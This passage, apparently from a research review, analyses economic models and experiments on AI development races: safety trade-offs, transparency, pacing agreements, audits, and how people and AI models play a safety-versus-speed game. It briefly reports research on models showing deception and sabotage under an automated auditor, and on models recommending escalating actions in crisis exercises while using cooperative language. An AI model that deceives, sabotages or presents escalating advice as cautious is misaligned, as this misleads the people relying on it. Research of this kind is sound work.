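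More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, one third if each team knows only its own, and five twelfths if both teams know both capabilities. Without this information, every team behaves like the average team. When teams learn more, weak ones see that they have little to lose, or close rivals see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

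The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that danger always rises as teams know more. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full openness can be safer than private knowledge, as in the last row of the table. When enmity is low, the leading team needs only a modest lead to be safe, and openness lets it see that it has one.

### Which results survive other assumptions

The information finding is the most fragile of the four. It depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, so that a lead only improves a state's odds. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, called decisiveness. With m = 1, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time, and with m = 10 it wins 88 percent of the time. In the case the paper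 plots, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When luck matters more, a small cut in safety no longer decides a close race, so close rivals have less reason to make one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects of information with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have made that contest less intense. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, made the American satellite programme more urgent by revealing that the race was close. These examples make the mechanism easier to believe, but they are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model and because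 a larger stock of missiles is not the same as less careful engineering.

The finding also depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that if firms can react to each other over time, seeing a rival's unreleased models can help them hold back, because a firm that speeds up soon provokes a reaction from the others. The option to wait also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology, and finds that a state that is behind and only moderately hostile does not deploy it unless it catches up with the leader.

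Publishing research is different from revealing how capable a team is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow down to the pace they would choose together. In the 2013 model, teams that knew they were equally capable would drop all precautions, because the gap Δ would be zero. The results differ because a team in the older model can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas Gan's labs immediately share whatever they gain. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete. Partial openness could therefore produce close rivals who can still pull ahead, which is the dangerous case in the older model.

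The results on enmity and the number of teams hold up better, although their size depends on there being one large prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line and that its leaders cannot keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If a team loses so little by coming second, e is low and the model predicts much less corner-cutting. Arbel and Tokson recognise that recursive self-improvement could give a leader a lasting advantage, but they doubt that it would, since returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still be bottlenecks.

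A race without a finish line can still put pressure on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe such a race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), with companies competing to stay ahead. The companies still have a reason to hurry if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and the gaps between them are small. Their beliefs about the prize also matter more than its true size, because they choose their safety levels before they find out what winning is worth.

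In newer models with different rules, adding competitors makes each one race harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Gan finds a similar result for labs that choose how much compute to use for capability research.

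Another assumption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Suppose instead that it hurt only the team that caused it, and that every loser got 1 − e whatever happened to the winner. Ignorant teams would then choose s = 1 − e + µ/n, up to 1. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the risk would halve. At e = 1, safety would not change. Shared disasters therefore make moderately hostile teams more reckless, because staying out of the race does not protect them from a rival's mistake. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gave a similar reason why firms might keep racing even if they expected AGI to do them more harm than good.

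Emery-Xu and colleagues varied this part of the model in two more ways. When the loser's carelessness could also contribute to a disaster, both states chose less safety, since each bore less of the consequences of its own choice. When one state feared a disaster less than the other, it took fewer precautions, and the more careful state responded by reducing its own somewhat.

### Whether buyers and regulators reward safety

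All these results assume that safety work slows a team down, and in the original model each unit of safety lowers the team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by k units instead, the first derivation would give s = µ/(ken). Five ignorant teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 face an 80 percent risk at k = 1 and a 60 percent risk at k = 0.5. At k = 0.2 or below, they choose complete safety. If safer products won more customers, and the revenue paid for faster research, k could be low enough that the race would no longer erode safety.

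Many industries seem to work this way. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but Askell and colleagues note that these companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that buyers, courts and regulators penalise drug companies for unsafe products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similar effect among businesses that build on the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

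Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, extends the argument to frontier developers, claiming that pressure to release new models has given them strong reasons to build better safety tools. One such tool is Anthropic's automated auditor, Petri, which is designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in models. Models' behaviour in its tests improved greatly over 2025, even as their capabilities grew.

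However, buyers can reward only the safety they can see. A customer soon notices a rude or unreliable chatbot, but Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the hidden risks of a complex model, and even its developer may be overconfident. Many of the people an AI system could harm never bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. Courts cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes. Regulators may act too slowly, or companies may move to more lenient countries.

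Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. It also predicts that the company supplying the underlying AI model may spend too little on safety, because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit. Rinehart concedes that nothing guarantees the improvement will continue as models become much more capable. Market rewards probably lower k for everyday faults, but they are weakest for the disasters the 2013 model is about.

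## When competing firms slow down and when they do not

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real companies can watch each other and change speed, so one that slows down might hope its rivals will follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why coordination is difficult when each side would prefer it. Researchers have recently built several economic models to study when self-interested firms would hold back, and how much more they would slow down if a rule bound all of them.

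### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard never falls as the leader gets further above the threshold, and a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

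Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they keep exactly to the threshold, each firm's profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. With a discount rate r, which measures how much less a firm values later profits, the two options are worth these multiples of current yearly profits:

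pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard increases with the distance from safety, the same comparison works with λ replaced by an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the varying hazard does.

With g = 0.5 and net profit growth of 10 percent a year from joint racing, racing adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth. It is therefore worth the risk to the firms only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

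Above this threshold, the two firms together prefer pacing, but the threshold is based only on their own profits and leaves out everyone else's losses. At a hazard of 4 percent a year they would rather race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33 percent. If the firms took even some of other people's losses into account, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Low, intermediate and high hazard

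Two firms that both prefer pacing may still race. Pacing becomes a possible equilibrium at the 5 percent line, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. With invented values of 30 percent a year for α and 20 percent for β, the higher cutoff is 15 percent a year.

When the hazard is below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not, because either firm could do better by switching to racing, however its rival responded. Between 5 and 15 percent, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 15 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. A firm with a small lead would then gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, because it would give up 15 percentage points of growth to avoid a hazard of more than 15 percent.

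In the intermediate range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the more likely the two are to end up in a race that neither wants.

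Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms do not always hold back. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may keep advancing for a time and then pause until its rival or safety catches up. If safety is already far behind, the leader never pauses, because during a long pause it would lose growth while its existing models stayed dangerous. A high hazard therefore helps only if firms respond early enough.

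Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. But when the hazard increases steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that both firms know the hazard. Experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, so two companies could easily believe they were in different regions of the model. A company that put the hazard at 2 percent a year would see no reason to slow down, even if its rival put it at 20 percent.

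### Why hidden models make pacing harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other builds. But AI companies have internal models that the public has not seen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a lag L between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, and the model does not affect profits or risk until then.

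A firm that secretly works at full speed while its rival holds back gains an extra lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the rival's speed as a fraction of full speed and L is the time before the rival can react. If g is 0.5 and L is six months, the extra lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

In this version, firms sustain pacing at intermediate hazard through a conditional commitment. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing too, and otherwise races forever. The threat of a permanent race deters cheating only if the rival discovers it soon enough. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest delay in discovery that still allows pacing is about one year at a hazard of 6 percent and about three years at 8 percent.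 At a hazard of 15 percent or more, firms can sustain pacing however long discovery takes. Secrecy undermines pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it to racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company, could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluator saw. Even then, quick detection would make pacing possible but not guarantee it, because joint racing also remains a Nash equilibrium however short the lag.

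*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and examines trust more closely. The danger comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops no longer adds to it. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point. If news travels very slowly, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time, and it may be rational for both to keep going until disaster is certain. If news travels faster, both always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first.

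Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, assuming the danger is already high enough for each firm to want to stop if the other does. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may stop at once or never. Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse here, because a firm that would have stopped unconditionally now loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

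### What competition for a prize adds

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn profits continuously, and neither wins outright. Gan adds a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whichever lab arrives first. His model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

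Consider whether to take one more month. If all the labs do so together, the total hazard over the takeoff falls by an amount V. They all arrive later, but nobody's chance of winning changes, so the month is worthwhile if V is at least r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that delays alone reduces the hazard by only V/N, where N is the number of labs, and it also becomes less likely to win. It accepts the extra month only if

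V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a racing lab needs a hazard reduction of about 8.3 percent to accept another month of delay. That is 33 times the reduction the labs would need under a common rule that limits every competitor's speed.

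| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the second row is very strict. At 0.06 percent of compute, capability research almost stops, and AI advances mainly because the labs' total compute doubles every six months. A rule that delayed the end of takeoff by only a year would still leave a 47 percent risk. Most of the benefit therefore depends on labs accepting a delay of about four years, which is much longer than most people mean by a modest slowdown.

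One lab acting alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. If the lab cuts its share to a more realistic 10 percent, its rivals hardly react and the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs cut to 10 percent.

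In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going more slowly and safely leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that competitors could either slow down or speed up. When N labs start level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab would have without the prize. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount. If the prize is worth less than the threshold, the others speed up. Nobody knows this ratio for real AI companies, so a company should not count on its rivals slowing down when it does.

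### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits that does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because a lab would still gain just as much from arriving early.

Audits could still make development safer by getting labs to do more safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent. The risk in a race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but under a common rule with the same safety spending it would be 4.1 percent. Part of the benefit disappears because labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive, losing roughly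 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how the model works, since audits affect neither the prize nor the number of labs. We can infer little from it about an auditor who could stop a dangerous training run, because Gan does not model oversight itself. A fall of 21 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would be a major achievement for any policy, even if the race continued at full speed.

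By contrast, if the labs immediately published every capability finding, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without needing a speed limit. No lab could keep a lead, and each would face all the danger its research added, because its findings would advance every lab at once. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

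Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. The forecasting group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to align. It also guessed that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk might fall to about 40 percent. Gan further assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect.

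The race in the first row of the table is therefore an input. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and adjusted κ until they did. The other rows show what follows if the scenario is right, and are not estimates of the danger from any real lab.

When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it, to 3.8 percent, but the reason for the race becomes less clear. In the 75 percent case, removing competition for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if each lab still counts only its own part of the hazard, but only 39 percent if labs already count all the hazard their research adds. The average of the two is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

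In some ranges, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes. This happens when

- takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months;
- the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent;
- a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49 percent; or
- more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones.

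Some of these ranges are quite plausible. Gan cites published forecasts with median takeoff lengths between 9 and 18 months, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. Labs may still race even when the model cannot fit 50 percent. If κ keeps its original value and takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, they spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research.

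A more basic assumption is that extra time makes AI safer. In the model, safety knowledge builds up every month and reduces all later danger. If safety knowledge did not build up this way, a delay would only expose people to risky systems for longer, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down. The 5.8 percent figure therefore depends on safety research making good use of the time.

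### Fewer firms, or firms with fewer resources

In Gan's table, the risk rises from 53 percent with two racing labs to 81 percent with four. Each added lab is another rival to take the prize from, and in this calculation it also reduces each lab's share of the total hazard. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

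Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms favours speed. They also identify a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect to lose by it, whereas in smaller markets firms expect to gain. This could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. In an article from UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita said that such calls need not be purely public-spirited, because industry-wide rules can relieve firms of the pressure to keep up.

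The critical size also affects whether limits on compute help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can make the result safer, because they can do more safety work alongside their capability research. Cutting their resources could then increase the risk. Dziuda suggested both reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. The model also provides a reason to create a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. However, merging labs would leave fewer people in control of AI, a drawback that a calculation of catastrophe risk does not include.

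### Whether transparency helps

Information usually makes a race more dangerous in the 2013 model, but it helps firms hold back in several newer models. These results can all be right because "transparency" means different things in different models.

| Model | What rivals can see | Whether they can react | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2013 model | How capable each team is | No | Usually more danger |
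| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How capable each state is | No | Less danger, unless a small lead almost decides the race |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Each other's internal models | Yes, at any time | Easier pacing |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Yes, by stopping for good | Easier stopping, except sometimes at intermediate trust |
| Gan | All capability findings | They share every advance | The pace of a common rule |

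In the 2013 model and its extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state learns how far ahead or behind it is but cannot use this information to reward restraint or punish cheating. A state may still give up if it learns that it is hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this effect in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not try to catch up with rivals they knew were far ahead.

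Openness is less dangerous when luck matters more, so it is more likely to help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work.

The atomic bomb shows how this can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built. Spending on the Manhattan Project later reached 0.4 percent of American GDP, and the first test went ahead even though Edward Teller still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example is only suggestive, since the war also gave the United States a strong reason to hurry. Still, if AI progress becomes more predictable as companies get close to superintelligence, publishing exactly how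 close they are could become more dangerous at the worst time.

Once firms can respond to each other, they can also use information to check that their rivals are still holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected this too, and suggested that states able to make agreements could use information to make their own behaviour depend on what the others do.

These two uses call for different disclosures. To sustain pacing, a company needs to know quickly whether its rivals are keeping to the agreed speed. It does not necessarily need to know how capable their best models are, and knowing this can make companies in a close race reckless. An embedded evaluator could, in principle, confirm to competitors that a company was keeping its promise without revealing how far ahead it was. If the evaluator found that the company had broken its promise, rivals would need to hear soon enough to respond.

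## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

Formal models of an AI race assume that competitors work out which move benefits them most, but real people may copy a rival, gamble when they are losing, or stay cautious when recklessness would benefit them more. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an online experiment that put people in a simple race and recorded when they gave up safety for speed. The Future of Life Institute helped fund Han's work. In August 2026, a team that included Han reported what AI models did in the same game.

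### A race between two companies

Each participant ran a company in a "technological race" against one other person. The instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices, positions and risks. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds.

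The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe raised the risk of a setback at the end of the race, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

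For players who never change their choice, these rules give the following average earnings in points.

| Behaviour | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| Only one always Unsafe: that player | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Only one always Unsafe: the Safe player | 5 | 5 | 5 |

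At 60 and 90 percent, two players do much better if both stay Safe. But a player who expects the other to be reckless still earns more by being reckless too, about five times as much at 60 percent but only slightly more at 90 percent. Cheating a little is also very tempting. In a nine-round race at 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins the prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average.

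### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made after the first round.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected more Safe choices at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict behaviour in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing about how they played. However, with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about nine percentage points or more between the two risk levels, so a smaller effect may exist.

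The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results failed to match their original model. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is significantly more often than in the other two groups in a simple comparison, but regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics show no clear difference. The three groups played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The people who faced a low risk may therefore have differed in other ways too.

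In exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not preregistered, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival (regression coefficient 0.61 to 0.64). Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

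When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was behind was also more likely to choose Unsafe, with the odds about 1.3 times as high for each step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han explain this as fear of falling behind, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant when the regression leaves out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. That may be because reckless players tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

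### How much the exploratory results prove

Researchers whose planned tests fail can look for many other patterns in the same data, and a few of these will look significant by chance. Such exploratory results are therefore mainly hypotheses for the next experiment, though they deserve more trust when they are strong or when independent evidence agrees with them.

The evidence that the rival's last move affects behavior is fairly strong. A coefficient that large would rarely arise by chance in a single planned test, and people in many earlier repeated-game experiments also copied their opponent's last move. The AI follow-up reran the regression on the public data and got almost identical coefficients, which makes a calculation error unlikely, but the rerun included no new participants.

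The size of the effect is less certain. The coefficient falls to 0.28, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start, rather than from one player responding to the other.

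The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although some of it comes from contests with much larger rewards. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that professional weightlifters, who have to announce in advance how much they will try to lift, took greater risks when they were just behind the leaders. *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, an earlier version of the study, reported that risk-taking increased down the ranking as far as sixth place, and that athletes near the bottom went back to safer attempts. Other researchers studied professional teams in a two-stage tournament and found no support for the idea that those who are behind take more risk.

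The weightlifters resemble the teams in the 2013 race model when every team knows every team's capability. Under that condition, a team cuts safety only if it is close enough to catch up. If companies behave the same way, the most dangerous competitor is one that is slightly behind. A company with no realistic chance of catching up would have less reason to take risks.

### The four strategies

To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally switch strategy at random. It has four strategies:

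- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

In its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk. People's behaviour changed far less with risk. The model fits the data better if its players choose more randomly, but this is weak support for the model because the researchers picked the strategies after seeing how participants had behaved.

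The sharp fall at 90 percent also depends on an unusual rule that losers never suffer a setback. A Conditionally Safe player who meets a reckless rival loses by half a step and so avoids any setback. In the 2013 model, a disaster harms every team, so a team cannot protect itself by coming second.

### AI models in the same race

The August 2026 follow-up compared people with seven AI models, each playing against itself in two-company races. People chose Unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so in 17 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

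The models also responded to risk in very different ways. The team reported the following rates of Unsafe play for five of them. The human rates exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
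| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 made the sharpest distinction, choosing Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

People varied much more than any one model did. When the team sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play, it found people in all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average without behaving like people. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but it was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's next choice. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 was most like people in this respect.

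The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so these races are a poor test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last, compared with 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead.

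It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The team tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also shifted when the team replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with single letters. Larger models may understand the game much better, but they could still be reacting to the word "Unsafe" more than to the payoffs.

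### If companies take advice from AI

These differences would matter if AI advised the people who decide how fast a company moves. Surveys give different impressions of how common such advice is. *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), from the research institute of Capgemini, which sells AI services, found that more than half of 500 executives used AI to support or inform strategic decisions, though some did so only selectively. In a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives reported by Fortune (2026), nearly 70 percent used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28 percent never used it.

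Advice can change how competitors treat each other even if they never communicate. In an experiment in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), participants given advice deliberately biased towards producing less did produce less than those without advice, and their profits rose over time. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers a world in which a few AI providers guide large numbers of people, and finds that the providers can sustain cooperation even when the underlying incentives work against it.

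Companies that take advice from the same AI model could end up racing less or more, depending on the model. Two companies that followed GPT-5-nano would mostly hold back, while two that followed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would mostly race. Instructions may matter even more than the choice of model. When the August team described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An executive who wants to race could therefore easily get advice that supports racing.

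Other experiments do not settle whether AI advice would generally be more cautious than human judgement. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models with people and concludes that the models tend to be fairer, more cooperative, or closer to a Nash equilibrium. But it found no comparison that used the games most like a race, in which everyone pays to compete and only one side wins. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

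In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crisis exercises as teams of students. The models picked the students' exact action 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. All six chose more severe actions as the crisis went on, but mostly justified them in terms of stability and cooperation. Evidently, a model's cautious language does not reliably indicate what it will recommend.

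### What a small game can show about companies and states

The prize in the human experiment was only £2, but higher stakes might not change behaviour very much. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes in several reasoning tasks a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. Participants took 40 percent longer to respond but made almost as many mistakes. Those tasks did not involve a rival, so the finding only partly resolves the concern about the small prize.

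A bigger problem is that the game differs from real competition between companies. A company's safety work involves many decisions by many people, and rivals can rarely see them. In the experiment, players saw every Unsafe choice immediately, which made it easy to respond in kind. They could not talk or make agreements, and no regulator oversaw them. A setback also harmed only the player who had caused it, so it was more like a product failure than a catastrophe that affects everyone. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often real companies cut corners. The experiment does make it more plausible that one company's corner-cutting encourages another's, even when neither is especially willing to take risks.

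Role-playing games are more realistic but much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. At least 39 sessions included players with expert knowledge. The companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players found it hard to reach agreements to slow down, and often deceived each other about whether they were keeping the agreements they made.

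These observations rely on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and decided the outcomes of players' actions. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Some of the findings also come from the game's rules. Companies often outpaced governments, but this is not independent evidence that real companies would, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

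### A better test

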